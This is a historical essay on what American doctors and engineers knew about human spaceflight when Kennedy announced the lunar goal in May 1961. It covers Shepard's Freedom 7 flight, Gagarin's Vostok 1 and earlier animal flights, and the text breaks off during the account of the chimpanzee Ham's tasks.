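# American human spaceflight experience when Kennedy announced the lunar goal in May 1961

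## The lunar goal and the American spaceflight record on 25 May 1961

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the decade ended. Only one American had been to space by then. Alan Shepard, a Navy test pilot, had flown a capsule named Freedom 7 on 5 May, landing in the Atlantic 15 minutes and 22 seconds after lift-off without orbiting the Earth. The only other person who had been to space was the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin, who had orbited the Earth once on 12 April.

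Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline. NASA's retrospective *Alan Shepard Becomes the First American in Space* calls the pledge a "risky commitment, based on a single 15-minute suborbital spaceflight". This is accurate about flight time but understates what doctors and engineers knew, since they also had animal flights, laboratory tests and calculations. Still, some of what they needed to know could not be learned from any fifteen-minute flight.

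### What Kennedy asked for

Kennedy made the request near the end of a 46-minute speech that was mostly about other things (NASA, *President Kennedy Proposes Moon Landing Goal in Speech to Congress*). In *Urgent National Needs* (1961), he discussed the recession, foreign aid, the Army, fallout shelters and disarmament before turning to space in the ninth of ten parts.

Kennedy said the country should aim at "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth" "before this decade is out". Neither a flight around the Moon nor a one-way trip would meet that goal. Engineers had until the end of 1969, a little over eight and a half years.

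Kennedy asked for money to develop a lunar spacecraft, rockets "much larger than any now being developed", and uncrewed probes to go ahead of the astronauts. He said the probes were important for "the survival of the man who first makes this daring flight". He put the cost of the expanded space effort, which also included a nuclear rocket and satellites for communications and weather, at $531 million in fiscal year 1962 and an estimated $7 billion to $9 billion more over the following five years. He said it would be better not to go at all than to go only half way.

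Kennedy mentioned Shepard once, to make a point about publicity. He argued that the United States ran an extra risk by flying in full view of the world, but that Shepard had shown that "this very risk enhances our stature when we are successful". He did not argue that the fifteen-minute flight had settled whether people could live or work in space. He said the country had the necessary resources and talents but had never made the decisions needed to use them, and he conceded that the Soviet Union's large rocket engines gave it a lead of many months.

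Political events that spring explain much of the announcement's timing. NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* cites Gagarin's flight, which had embarrassed the United States, and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a few days later. Kennedy wanted a goal that the United States had a strong chance of reaching first.

### From Sputnik to Freedom 7

On 7 October 1958, six days after NASA opened, its administrator, T. Keith Glennan, approved a plan to put a man in space and recover him. The plan became Project Mercury, the first American human spaceflight programme. Glennan set up the Space Task Group to run it, under the engineer Robert Gilruth at Langley Research Center in Virginia. According to NASA, the group's initial core was 45 people, 35 from Langley and ten from a sister centre in Cleveland. The McDonnell Aircraft Corporation built the capsule, which had one seat and a blunt end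 to take the heat of re-entry.

Project Mercury used two military missiles as launch vehicles. The Redstone could carry a Mercury capsule above the atmosphere but not into orbit. NASA reserved the larger Atlas for orbital flights, the programme's real aim. Early plans called for up to seven Redstone flights to test the capsule before anyone moved on to the Atlas. By May 1961 no astronaut had flown on an Atlas.

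Anything doctors learned from Mercury about the human body in space would come from an unusual sample of men. President Eisenhower had decided that the astronauts would be military test pilots, and NASA wanted them under 40, in excellent physical condition, and with 1,500 hours in jets. The selectors started with 508 files and gave 32 volunteers a week of medical examinations. They put 31 of those men through another week of stress tests, including centrifuges and altitude chambers, and then picked seven.

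| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite |
| 7 October 1958 | Glennan approves the project that becomes Mercury |
| 5 November 1958 | The Space Task Group formally comes into existence |
| 9 April 1959 | NASA presents the seven Mercury astronauts |
| 28 July 1960 | NASA announces the name Apollo for its next spacecraft |
| December 1960 | A Mercury capsule makes its first successful test flight on a Redstone, with nobody aboard |
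| 31 January 1961 | The chimpanzee Ham flies the suborbital route planned for an astronaut |
| 24 March 1961 | NASA flies one more uncrewed Redstone test, because of a fault on Ham's flight |
| 12 April 1961 | Gagarin orbits the Earth once |
| 5 May 1961 | Shepard flies Freedom 7 |
| 25 May 1961 | Kennedy asks Congress for a lunar landing |

Kennedy gave his speech twenty days after Shepard's flight, but some accounts get the timing wrong. *Need More Chimp Flights* (Jennings and Charles, 2020), an otherwise careful history of Mercury's medical disputes, places the speech within two weeks of the flight. The JFK Library's *Space Program* page reads as though Shepard flew after the speech.

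### Suborbital flight, orbital flight and weightlessness

A spacecraft on a suborbital flight rises above the atmosphere but moves too slowly to stay up, so it falls back within minutes. A spacecraft in orbit is also falling, but its sideways speed keeps it from getting any lower. At about 7.8 km/s (17,500 miles per hour), a craft near the Earth travels so far in one second that the ground curves away beneath it by nearly five metres, roughly the distance it falls in that time. Freedom 7 reached about 2.3 km/s (5,180 miles per hour), according to *Suborbital Flights into Space*, a chapter of NASA's official history of Mercury.

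A body in free fall is weightless because nothing presses on it, not because gravity has gone, as the shorthand "zero g" leads some people to think. At Freedom 7's highest point, 116.5 miles up, gravity was still about 94% as strong as on the ground, but the astronaut and the capsule were falling together, so the seat no longer pushed on his back. Weightlessness starts when the engine stops and lasts until the craft fires a rocket or meets enough air to slow it down. It lasted about five minutes on a suborbital Redstone flight but can last for days in orbit, so the difference between the two kinds of flight matters a great deal to the medical evidence.

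Before and after the weightless part of the flight, while the rocket accelerates and while the air brakes the capsule, the seat pushes on the astronaut much harder than the ground does on Earth. Engineers measure this in g, where 1 g is normal gravity on Earth. At 6 g, a 70-kilogram man feels as if he weighed 420 kilograms. A spaceflight therefore takes the body from high g to zero and back to high g, while also exposing it to heat, noise, vibration and anxiety. Doctors called these "combined stresses". They worried about the combined effect as well as each stress separately, since a man might cope with each alone and still fail under all of them together.

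### Apollo before the speech

Apollo already existed in May 1961 as a plan to fly around the Moon. The historian John Logsdon, in *Project Apollo*, traces the idea to a NASA committee that met in the spring of 1959. Some members wanted a landing as the agency's stated goal, while others preferred the more modest flight around the Moon. NASA included both in the long-range plan it published that December, with the first launches of a programme leading to the flight around the Moon scheduled for 1965 to 1967 and the landing for "beyond 1970".

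When NASA described Apollo to industry in July 1960, George Low, its head of human spaceflight, warned that nobody had officially approved the programme. The guidelines for bidders followed in September. They specified a crew of three, a flight time of 14 days, and a weight of no more than 6,800 kilograms on lunar missions, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, the history of the lunar spacecraft by Courtney Brooks, James Grimwood and Loyd Swenson. The crew would reconnoitre the Moon without landing, partly because planners assumed that the launch vehicles then in prospect could manage a trip around the Moon but could not support a landing, according to *The Apollo Spacecraft*, a chronology of the programme.

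Eisenhower's last budget contained no money for Apollo, and Mercury was still the only approved human spaceflight programme. In January 1961 senior NASA officials began to shift their attention from reconnaissance to a lunar landing. *The Transmutation of Mercury*, a chapter on the origins of the later Gemini programme, treats this change as a turning point. Kennedy's speech moved the landing, which NASA had planned for after 1970, into the 1960s and made it the purpose of Apollo, whose spacecraft still existed only as a design.

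### Three open questions

According to NASA's *Project Mercury Overview*, Mercury's official objectives were to put a crewed spacecraft in orbit, investigate how well a man could perform there, and recover both safely. These objectives reflected uncertainty about whether people could withstand weightlessness and do useful work in space, and whether a small cabin could keep them alive. Mae Mills Link (1965) wrote in *Space Medicine in Project Mercury* that ground research had provided only limited information about weightlessness, strong g forces, combined stresses, radiation, disorientation and toxic hazards in the spacecraft.

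Weightlessness prompted the longest list of medical fears. Jennings and Charles have compiled the concerns that preceded Mercury, which range from nausea, disorientation and irregular heartbeat through urinary retention and loss of bone mineral to sleeplessness and hallucinations. Some were guesses, but others followed from ordinary physiology. The circulation works against the weight of the blood, and muscles and bones work against the weight of the body, so it was reasonable to ask what would happen when that load vanished and when it returned during re-entry. The effects could also depend on how long weightlessness lasted, since a man might feel well for five minutes but be unable to stand after a week. In his introduction to Link's book, W. Randolph Lovelace, the physician who had chaired NASA's first life-sciences committee, accepted that Mercury's flights were too short to define the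 problems of prolonged weightlessness.

Mercury's designers did not know how a man would react in space or whether he could work there, so they made the capsule's critical functions fully automatic, with automatic backups. They also gave the pilot manual control of the capsule's attitude, the direction in which it points. A confused or clumsy pilot would not doom the flight, and a competent one could take over. The Apollo guidelines of 1960 relied more on a competent crew, whom they described as active participants in the mission. That design would have needed rethinking if astronauts had proved unable to read instruments or move their hands accurately.

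The third question looked more like engineering. A sealed cabin needs an environmental control system to supply oxygen, remove exhaled carbon dioxide, and keep pressure and temperature within bounds. Lovelace wrote that the 1958 decision to begin human spaceflight had rested on a "confident assumption" that technology could provide all this. Much of Mercury's equipment did come from existing designs, although the instruments for sensing oxygen and carbon dioxide were among the exceptions. On a two-week flight, supplies run down, small leaks add up, and equipment has far longer to break than on a 15-minute flight. For Apollo, planners also wanted radiation protection and a cabin in which three people could work in shirtsleeves.

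Experts disagreed on these questions. Flight surgeons tended to see space medicine as an extension of aviation medicine and expected a short flight to go well, while many academic biologists wanted more animal experiments before anyone risked a man's life.

### What "fifteen minutes" counts

By 25 May 1961, American astronauts had spent fifteen minutes on flights into space. Gagarin's 108-minute flight brought the total for all people to about two hours. Americans knew more about human spaceflight than fifteen minutes of flight would suggest. Shepard had flown 120 simulated Redstone missions in trainers before his flight, and he reported afterwards that its resemblance to the training had made it seem almost routine. According to the agency's overview of Mercury, much of NASA engineers' confidence in 1958 came from hundreds of earlier studies of the human factors in spaceflight.

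It would be a mistake to add all this up as if an hour in a simulator were an hour in space. A simulator on the ground cannot remove a man's weight for five minutes, and a good result in one test may not survive the presence of the other stresses. Six kinds of evidence bear on the three questions, and they are good for different things:

- Crewed flights exposed people to all the stresses of a real flight at once. There were two of them, Freedom 7 and Gagarin's Vostok 1, and both were short.
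- Animal flights had begun years earlier, and some had lasted much longer. Doctors could measure an animal's pulse and breathing, but the animal could not describe what it felt or do a pilot's job.
- Aircraft, balloons, centrifuges and sealed chambers allowed tests on people, often with better instruments than a capsule could carry. Each reproduced only part of a spaceflight.
- Expert judgement filled the spaces between the measurements. Its worth depends on who was judging and on what they had seen.
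- Calculation worked well for speeds, trajectories and quantities of oxygen. It worked much less well for bodies, since nobody had equations for how a person would feel after a week without weight.
- Flights after May 1961 eventually answered most of the questions. They can show whether the hopes and fears of 1961 were sound, but nobody had their results when Kennedy spoke.

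## Evidence from crewed flights: Freedom 7 and Vostok 1

NASA learned a good deal from Shepard's fifteen-minute flight because it recorded the flight closely. A camera filmed his face at six frames a second, sensors sent readings of his heartbeat, breathing and temperature to the ground, and engineers could compare the capsule's movements with his practice runs. NASA's *Conference on Medical Results of the First U.S. Manned Suborbital Space Flight* (1961) consists of ten papers that doctors, engineers and two astronauts presented in Washington on 6 June 1961. The meeting came twelve days after Kennedy's speech, but doctors had examined and questioned Shepard within about two days of his landing, so NASA already had much of this evidence when Kennedy spoke.

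### The flight, phase by phase

Shepard had been lying in the capsule for more than four hours when the Redstone lifted off at 9:34 a.m. Clouds, a faulty power unit in the rocket and a computer error had delayed the launch. Shepard told the June conference that the wait had not dulled his alertness, which he took as a good sign for orbital flights.

Shepard's ride was smooth for about 45 seconds. The rocket then began to shake as it passed through the speed of sound and the air pressed hardest on it. About 88 seconds after lift-off, his helmet was bouncing so hard that he could not read his dials. The vibration eased within seconds, and NASA planned to put more foam behind the astronaut's head and a smoother fairing where the capsule met the rocket. Instruments could have recorded the vibration on an uncrewed flight, but it took a pilot to discover that it blurred his vision.

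Shepard kept talking as the acceleration increased. NASA's *Postlaunch Report for Mercury-Redstone No. 3* (1961), which times his 78 radio transmissions to the second, shows him reading out fuel, cabin pressure and oxygen at 4 g and calling out 5 g a few seconds later. The engine shut down at 142 seconds, with Shepard under 6.3 g, and the capsule separated from the rocket ten seconds later. Shepard said afterwards that he had been weightless before he realised it. He noticed a loose washer floating beside his left ear, grabbed for it and missed.

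| Time after lift-off (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:28 | The buffeting is at its roughest |
| 2:22 | The Redstone's engine shuts down, at 6.3 g |
| 2:32 | The capsule separates from the rocket |
| 3:04 | Shepard starts to take over the controls |
| 5:11 | The capsule reaches its highest point, 116.5 miles |
| 5:14 | The first of three braking rockets fires |
| 7:48 | The air begins to slow the capsule |
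| 8:20 | Deceleration peaks at 11.6 g |
| 10:15 | The main parachute opens |
| 15:22 | The capsule lands in the Atlantic |

Re-entry was the harshest part. The load climbed from almost nothing to its peak in about half a minute. Shepard called out "3, 6, 9" as it rose, and for the next half-minute he transmitted little except the word "okay". He reported no trouble breathing and no narrowing of his vision, the first sign of an approaching blackout. The peak loads of 6.3 g and 11.6 g come from NASA's official history of Mercury, while speakers at the June conference gave 6.2 g and 11.0 g. The difference does not affect any conclusion about what Shepard could tolerate. Some accounts give a flight time of 15 minutes 28 seconds, but the landing time in NASA's log is 15 minutes 22 seconds.

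Shepard spent a third of that time hanging under the main parachute. He was weightless for another third, 5 minutes and 4 seconds by NASA's count, but the braking rockets fired in the middle of it and pressed him into his couch for 23 seconds at up to about 1 g. His longest unbroken spell of weightlessness lasted about 2 minutes and 40 seconds, by NASA's timings.

### Three ways to steer

NASA's main test of Shepard as a working pilot was whether he could control the capsule's attitude. In space, attitude affects a capsule's path only when a rocket is firing. To leave orbit, an astronaut has to fire braking rockets, or retrorockets, and if the capsule points the wrong way it can land far from the recovery ships or fail to come down. The rockets also twist the capsule as they burn, because they never line up perfectly with its centre of mass, so the astronaut or an automatic system has to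 hold it steady. Robert Voas, the psychologist in charge of astronaut training, and his colleagues told the conference that controlling attitude while the retrorockets fired was the hardest manoeuvre an astronaut had to make, and the most critical on an orbital flight.

Freedom 7 was a safe flight on which to try manual attitude control, since the capsule would fall back into the atmosphere whatever Shepard did. The task was also a good test of some medical fears, because a man who was confused or misled by his sense of balance would struggle to read an attitude dial and make small, accurate movements with one hand.

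Shepard's capsule had three control modes:

- In automatic mode, gyroscopes and sensors that tracked the Earth's horizon worked out which way the capsule was pointing, and the control system fired small hydrogen peroxide jets to correct it.
- In manual mode, Shepard moved a stick with his right hand to open the valves of a second set of jets, which had their own fuel tank. Moving the stick forward or back pitched the capsule, moving it sideways rolled it, and twisting it turned the capsule left or right (yaw).
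- In fly-by-wire mode, the same stick worked electrical switches that fired the automatic system's jets.

Shepard took manual control one axis at a time, starting with pitch just after the three-minute mark, then yaw, then roll, while the automatic system controlled the remaining axes. Less than a minute later he had all three. According to *Suborbital Flights into Space*, the capsule handled much like the simulator, although his radio drowned out the sound of the jets and the wrist of his suit bumped into his personal parachute when he tried to yaw. That account places his change to fly-by-wire before the retrorockets fired, but the radio log and Shepard's own report both place it afterwards, which means he controlled the capsule through retrofire on the purely manual system.

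Nobody had flown such a capsule before, so Voas and his colleagues compared Shepard's flight with his simulator runs. They used the largest deviations in ten runs from the week before launch as limits, and in flight he stayed within them almost all the time. They also compared five set manoeuvres with six of the simulator runs, and four matched. In the fifth, a roll, Shepard stopped at about 12 degrees instead of 20 because he was running out of time.

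The simulator runs involved no pressure suit, acceleration, noise, heat or weightlessness. If Shepard flew about as well in space as he did in those conditions, the combined stresses of a real flight had not reduced his skill much. This is good evidence against gross impairment but weaker evidence against a slight loss of skill, because the standard was the worst moments of ten runs, and a pilot could get somewhat clumsier and still meet it. Voas and his colleagues also pointed out that the simulator did not reproduce the capsule's behaviour exactly, so some of the difference between the two sets of results was not due to Shepard.

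Retrofire went less smoothly than the comparison suggests. According to NASA's history, Shepard noticed shortly before the rockets fired that the capsule was pitched at 20 to 25 degrees instead of 34, and he was still working on the problem when they went off. Voas and his colleagues described his attitude during retrofire as fairly steady and, if the rockets had twisted the capsule about as much as the simulator did, well within the limits for an orbital mission. But a steady attitude can still be off target, and on an orbital flight a ten-degree error at retrofire would have moved the landing point.

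The film and radio recordings gave a more general picture of how Shepard was doing. Analysts used the film to work out which instruments he was looking at in each 20-second block. He looked at the cabin pressure gauge as the cabin sealed, the attitude dials while he was manoeuvring, and the accelerometer during re-entry. They found no wandering attention, no staring at a single dial, and no nystagmus, the involuntary flicking of the eyes that can accompany a disturbed sense of balance. The instrument readings he radioed down agreed with the capsule's telemetry. That October, after a second crewed Redstone flight, Hammack and Heberlig (1961) reviewed the whole programme in a conference paper and concluded that man "can assume a primary role in space". The Freedom 7 data support that conclusion, at least for a few minutes of attitude control.

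### Small mistakes

Shepard made several mistakes, and it is worth asking whether weightlessness caused any of them.

While waiting on the pad, Shepard had put a grey filter in his periscope to cut the sun's glare, and he forgot to remove it before launch. When he reached for the filter knob in space, the pressure gauge on his wrist hit the abort handle, so he pulled his hand back and left the filter in place. He could still tell land from cloud through it and identify Lake Okeechobee in Florida and Andros Island in the Bahamas, but he could not see any city.

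Later Shepard looked for stars through the capsule's two small portholes. He saw none, which he attributed to the sun's angle and the light level, and the search put him behind schedule. The light that signals the start of re-entry then came on about a minute earlier than he expected from his simulator runs. He had intended to be on manual control by then but was a few seconds late. On the way down he forgot to read out his altitude between 80,000 and 90,000 feet because he was worrying about the parachute.

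When Shepard changed to fly-by-wire, he was supposed to close the manual system's valve. He could not remember afterwards whether he had, and telemetry indicated that he had not. With both systems open, the capsule drew fuel from both tanks, which could have been a serious waste on a long flight. It did no harm on this short one. When the first parachute opened, Shepard reported that he still had 70 per cent of the automatic system's fuel and 90 per cent of the manual system's.

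Overwork explains these lapses better than weightlessness does. The filter mistake happened on the ground. NASA had given Shepard 27 flight events to monitor, in addition to talking, steering and looking out at the view. Voas and his colleagues noted that he made more manoeuvres in the five weightless minutes than pilots typically attempt in a similar period of an aircraft test flight. Shepard said that the re-entry problem could be solved by adding just a little time to the schedule. A slight effect of weightlessness on memory or attention could still have contributed to the lapses, and a single flight could not rule that out.

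Shepard coped well with the one fault in the capsule's sequence of indicator lights. The capsule was due to jettison its retrorocket pack sixty seconds after the rockets began firing, and a green light should have come on, but it did not. Shepard had heard a noise and seen a strap fall away, and Deke Slayton, the astronaut talking to him from the control centre, told him that telemetry showed the pack had gone. Shepard pressed the manual override and the light came on.

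### Pulse, weight and cabin heat

Shepard's pulse was about 80 beats a minute for most of the countdown. It reached 108 half a minute before lift-off, 126 at lift-off, and 138 as the engine cut out and the capsule separated. During the weightless period it fell unevenly to 108, even though he was busiest then. It rose to 132 about half a minute after the peak of re-entry, and the last reading, after the capsule hit the water, was 111. His breathing rate peaked at 40 breaths a minute during launch and fell to 20 by the end of weightlessness. His temperature stayed close to 99 °F (37 °C).

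The doctors William Augerson and Patrick Laughlin analysed these figures for NASA and compared them with those from Shepard's rides on the centrifuge, a long rotating arm that had exposed him to the same g forces on the ground. His pulse was higher in flight. Excitement probably accounts for much of the difference, but pulse alone is not enough to distinguish excitement from the physical strain of combined stresses. The most reassuring finding is that his pulse fell during weightlessness, since a heart in serious difficulty would not be expected to slow down while Shepard was busy.

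The medical data from Shepard's flight had gaps. No blood-pressure device was ready for the capsule, so doctors could not tell how his circulation adjusted to weightlessness or to the return of g-forces. The breathing sensor, mounted by his microphone, detected moving air, so it measured the rate of his breathing but not the volume, and it lost the signal when he moved his head. One of the two heart traces had deteriorated two hours before lift-off, but the other was usable and showed no significant abnormality.

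The physical examinations turned up little:

| Measurement | Before flight | After flight |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 169 lb 4 oz | 167 lb 4 oz on the ship; 166 lb 4 oz three hours after lift-off |
| Resting pulse | 68 | 100 on the ship; 76 three hours after lift-off |
| Time for pulse to settle after exercise | 2¼ minutes | 3 minutes |
| Noradrenaline in the blood, µg per litre (normal 4 to 8) | 5.2 | 12.9 at first; 3.3 two days later |
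| Lungs | Clear | Crackling at the base of both, which cleared with coughing |

Shepard's three-pound weight loss, raised noradrenaline and crackling lungs did not point to weightlessness. The flight lasted fifteen minutes, but about eleven hours separated the two weighings, and he had spent much of that time in a pressure suit. A centrifuge session had also raised noradrenaline, a hormone the body releases under stress, above the normal range, though not as far as the flight had. The crackling was familiar too, as doctors had often found small areas of collapsed lung in men who had breathed pure oxygen at low pressure while under high g.

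Carmault Jackson and the other doctors who wrote up the examinations concluded only that Shepard appeared to have paid "a very small physiologic price for his journey". They warned that there was some danger in discussing a single experience, and that examinations before and after a flight would miss any change that wore off within minutes of landing. If five minutes without weight had slightly disturbed Shepard's circulation, for example, it might well have recovered before anyone examined him.

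The environmental control system worked. The cabin sealed at about 5.5 pounds per square inch of nearly pure oxygen, a little over a third of normal air pressure, and held that pressure. Cabin temperature ranged from 92 to 100 °F (33 to 38 °C) according to NASA's history, although Augerson and Laughlin gave a high of 111 °F (44 °C) during the descent. Shepard was cooler inside his ventilated suit, at about 75 °F (24 °C) for most of the flight and 82 °F (28 °C) during re-entry. He used part of one of the two oxygen bottles, each with a 28-hour supply.

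Freedom 7 flew for fifteen minutes, less than one per cent of 28 hours, so it was hardly a test of endurance. It confirmed that the oxygen supply, fans and cooling worked together in a real flight, including a few minutes of weightlessness, when gravity could not help move the water. Slayton told the conference that nobody had yet devised a fully satisfactory gauge for small amounts of carbon dioxide, and that the astronauts expected to detect a build-up from their own symptoms.

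### One healthy test pilot, five weightless minutes

Some physiologists had feared that even a few minutes of weightlessness would disorient an astronaut, and some psychologists had worried about his mental state. During his flight on 5 May, Shepard stayed oriented, spoke clearly, read instruments correctly and steered the spacecraft. This one flight was enough to refute the claims that weightlessness immediately disables everyone and that a person cannot operate a spacecraft's controls without his weight to hold him in his seat.

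Generalizing from one success to people in general is much harder. Suppose weightlessness disabled a fraction *p* of all pilots. The chance of *n* different pilots all coming through unharmed would then be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If one pilot in ten was vulnerable, the first pilot would still come through unharmed nine times out of ten. Ruling out a risk that large with 95 per cent confidence would take 29 unharmed pilots in a row. This calculation also treats the pilots as a random sample, but NASA hand-picked its astronauts. An equipment fault that affected one flight in twenty would most likely not have appeared either.

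Freedom 7's five minutes of weightlessness were too short to study slow effects. Bone and muscle do not waste measurably in that time, and no one could learn from the flight whether a man would sleep, keep his appetite or grow careless over several days.

After the programme's first orbital flight, White and Laughlin listed four possible explanations for the absence of quick effects in *Life Sciences Activities Associated with Project Mercury*. The body might adapt quickly to weightlessness, the sensors and the astronauts' own impressions might be too crude to pick up small, passing changes, the flights might have been too short for changes to develop, or their brevity and the tight straps might together have kept bad effects from appearing. The first explanation would have been very good news for anyone planning a trip to the Moon, but the other three would have left the question open. Shepard's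 data do not favour any of the four. He lay strapped into a couch moulded to his body, in a space about as roomy as a fighter cockpit, so his flight was a poor test of whether free movement would make a man sick. White and Laughlin judged that the suborbital flights had been too short to establish any physiological trend.

### Vostok 1

Gagarin's single orbit filled some of these gaps. He was weightless for more than an hour of the 108-minute flight, and he returned from orbital speed, which no American would do until 1962. His survival showed that a person could withstand a complete orbital flight, including high g during reentry after a much longer period of weightlessness than Shepard's.

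However, Americans learned less from Vostok 1 than from Freedom 7 about how well a pilot could fly a spacecraft. Gagarin did not steer, because automatic systems pointed the ship and fired its braking rocket, and the manual controls stayed locked unless he entered a code. His job was to watch the instruments, report by radio, write down his observations, and try eating and drinking. He could do all of these, which suggested that he was not confused or seriously nauseated.

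Gagarin's flight added a second person to the sample, which strengthened the evidence only slightly. If half of all pilots were vulnerable, two flights in a row would still go well one time in four. Gagarin was also no more typical than Shepard. The Soviets had chosen him from a group of pilots who had already passed medical and psychological examinations and then trained on centrifuges, in soundproof cabins and on aircraft flights with short spells of weightlessness.

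The larger difficulty was that outsiders had few details and could not trust all of them. The Soviet government announced the flight but showed little of it, and some people abroad doubted that anyone had flown. Two days later, at a space science symposium in Florence, the senior Soviet delegate, A. A. Blagonravov, told reporters that the ship had no portholes and that Gagarin had seen the Earth by "radio", as The Springfield News-Leader (1961) reported from the Associated Press. He did not explain what he meant, and Vostok did have portholes. For years, Soviet officials also hid that Gagarin had ejected from the capsule and landed on his own parachute. Turkish journalists who had watched the films of both flights asked the Soviet consul general why the Soviet film showed so much of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and so little of the flight.

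American officials did not generally share that doubt, but they had little medical information about Gagarin's flight, the longer of the two. The June conference papers gave Shepard's pulse alongside the g forces minute by minute and compared his blood tests with earlier ones, but nothing comparable existed for Gagarin.

American knowledge of Soviet space medicine was still incomplete ten months later. In *The Soviet Bioastronautics Research Program* (1962), a secret assessment, the CIA judged that the Soviets had moved substantially ahead of the United States. By then they had also kept a second cosmonaut in orbit for a day. But the agency took much of its account of cosmonaut selection and training from Soviet statements, and it had no direct evidence of training at any specific location. It also considered the known Soviet body sensors inadequate for the type and amount of information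 the Soviets wanted. If that was right, Gagarin's own doctors may have had less data than American doctors imagined.

Before Kennedy announced the lunar goal, Brigadier General Don Flickinger, who headed the Air Force's life-sciences work on space, told a House committee that the Soviet Union was three and a half to four years ahead in the ability to keep men in space for long periods. He said he was shocked by the Soviet knowledge that Gagarin's Vostok 1 orbit had revealed, according to a report of his newly published testimony in the N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet Lead in Space Race*. His estimate concerned Soviet know-how in keeping a crew alive, not how the body copes with long periods of weightlessness, which a 108-minute flight could not have shown.

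## Evidence from animal flights

By May 1961, rockets had carried animals for more than a decade, and two Soviet dogs had returned alive after a full day in orbit, about thirteen times as long as Gagarin's flight. Doctors could fly animals on rockets and in capsules they did not yet trust with a man. They could also take more measurements from an animal, for example by stitching electrodes under its skin.

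The drawback of animal flights is that a doctor who has seen a chimpanzee safely complete a flight still has to show that a man would respond in the same way, or would differ by a known amount.

### American monkeys, 1948 to 1960

The first five monkeys that American researchers launched, between 1948 and early 1951, all died. One rocket exploded, and on the other flights the parachutes failed. *Animals and Man in Space*, a Navy chronology by Beischer and Fregly, records that instruments on the fourth flight nevertheless transmitted the monkey's heartbeat and breathing for almost the whole flight. In September 1951 a monkey and 11 mice landed alive after a flight to 71 kilometres, but the monkey died two hours later. Two more monkeys, Pat and Mike, survived a flight to 62 kilometres in May 1952.

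*Exploring the Human Factor*, a chapter of NASA's official history of Mercury, reports that the Air Force team found no adverse effects on the animals of the last three flights. Most of the monkeys were anaesthetised, however, so their flights showed that the heart and lungs keep working through a few minutes of flight, but not whether flight causes confusion.

Military missile programs then used nearly all the available rockets, and American animal launches stopped until 1958. That December a Jupiter missile carried a conscious squirrel monkey 290 miles up, but the Navy never found the nose cone. On 28 May 1959 another Jupiter carried the monkeys Able and Baker to 300 miles, and a ship recovered both. A flight that high gives roughly nine minutes of weightlessness, nearly twice as long as a Redstone flight. Their survival was therefore good evidence that a primate could withstand a longer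 and higher flight than NASA was planning for its first astronaut.

The flights of two rhesus monkeys, Sam and Miss Sam, are limited evidence that animals could survive spaceflight. Jennings and Charles list both among the animals that demonstrated survival in the spaceflight environment, but neither was weightless for long. Sam reached only 280,000 feet (85 kilometres) in December 1959, and Miss Sam reached only 49,000 feet (15 kilometres) the following month, not much higher than an airliner flies. NASA launched them on a small rocket called Little Joe and fired the capsule's escape rocket during the climb to find out whether a passenger could withstand the jolt of an emergency escape.

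### Soviet dogs

Soviet researchers kept flying animals after the Americans had stopped. Beischer and Fregly list fifteen flights to between 100 and 110 kilometres by 1956, each carrying two dogs. In 1957 larger rockets took pairs of dogs above 200 kilometres and gave them about six minutes of weightlessness. One dog in each pair was awake and the other anaesthetised, which could help separate the physical effects of flight from the effects of fright. A dog named Otvazhnaya had made five flights by July 1960.

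Laika, the first animal in orbit, was launched on 3 November 1957 in a satellite that could not return. Beischer and Fregly dated her death to the sixth day and assumed she had run out of oxygen. Anyone relying on such accounts in 1961 would have thought that a dog had survived weightlessness for most of a week. In 2002, a Russian scientist disclosed that she had died of overheating within hours of launch.

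The flights that mattered most for human spaceflight were those of the spaceship that became Vostok:

| Launch | Dogs | Flight time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August 1960 | Belka and Strelka | 24 hours | Both recovered alive |
| 1 December 1960 | Pchelka and Mushka | 24 hours | Ship destroyed during re-entry |
| 9 March 1961 | Chernushka | 1 hour 45 minutes | Recovered alive |
| 25 March 1961 | Zvezdochka | 1 hour 45 minutes | Recovered alive |

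An earlier test without animals had also failed in May 1960, when the ship climbed instead of descending as commanded. The Soviets had therefore recovered three of the five ships. The two flights of March 1961 each carried a dog and a dummy cosmonaut and made a single orbit, as Gagarin did a few weeks later.

Soviet scientists reported no noticeable change in the main bodily functions of the dogs Belka and Strelka after their day in orbit. This was the best evidence anyone had in May 1961 about weightlessness lasting longer than a couple of hours, and no American animal had yet orbited. But it came from only two animals, and outsiders could not check most of it. Beischer and Fregly found the published Soviet accounts so inconsistent that they could not put the earlier rocket flights in a reliable order.

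### Ham's flight

Ham, a male chimpanzee about three years and eight months old and weighing 37 pounds, flew the astronauts' suborbital route on 31 January 1961. His handlers chose him from six trained animals the day before. He lay in a couch with a sealed lid, and the couch took its oxygen from the circuit that would later supply an astronaut's suit. *Results of the Project Mercury Ballistic and Orbital Chimpanzee Flights* (Henry and Mosely, 1963) states that NASA mainly intended to prove the life-support equipment and did not plan an extensive study of weightlessness.

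The Redstone pushed too hard. A small valve failed to regulate the flow of hydrogen peroxide to the steam generator that drove the fuel pumps, so the pumps ran too fast and the engine used up its liquid oxygen early. The fall in engine pressure triggered the abort system, which fired the capsule's escape rocket. Ham had been under between 6 and 7 g. The escape rocket took him briefly to 17 g and sent the capsule off about 17 per cent faster than planned. It had also lost its retrorockets in the abort, so nothing slowed it before it reached the air. *Tests Versus Time in the Race for Space*, another chapter of the official history, compares the plan with the result:

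| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest height | 115 miles | 157 miles |
| Distance from launch site | 290 miles | 422 miles |
| Weightlessness | 4.9 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Peak load on re-entry | About 12 g | 14.7 g |

At almost the same time as the abort, vibration shook loose a pin that held an air valve shut. Cabin pressure fell from 5.5 pounds per square inch to 1, far too low for a chimpanzee or a man to survive. Ham's sealed couch held its pressure, and he was unharmed. The suit circuit had passed a more demanding test than NASA had planned.

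### Two levers

Ham had trained for 219 hours to do two tasks during the flight. The first tested whether he could keep up a routine. Each press of the right-hand lever postponed a mild electric shock to his feet by 15 seconds, so he could avoid shocks by pressing steadily. The second task measured how quickly he noticed a signal and responded to it. A blue light came on about every two minutes, and Ham had five seconds to press the left-hand lever.

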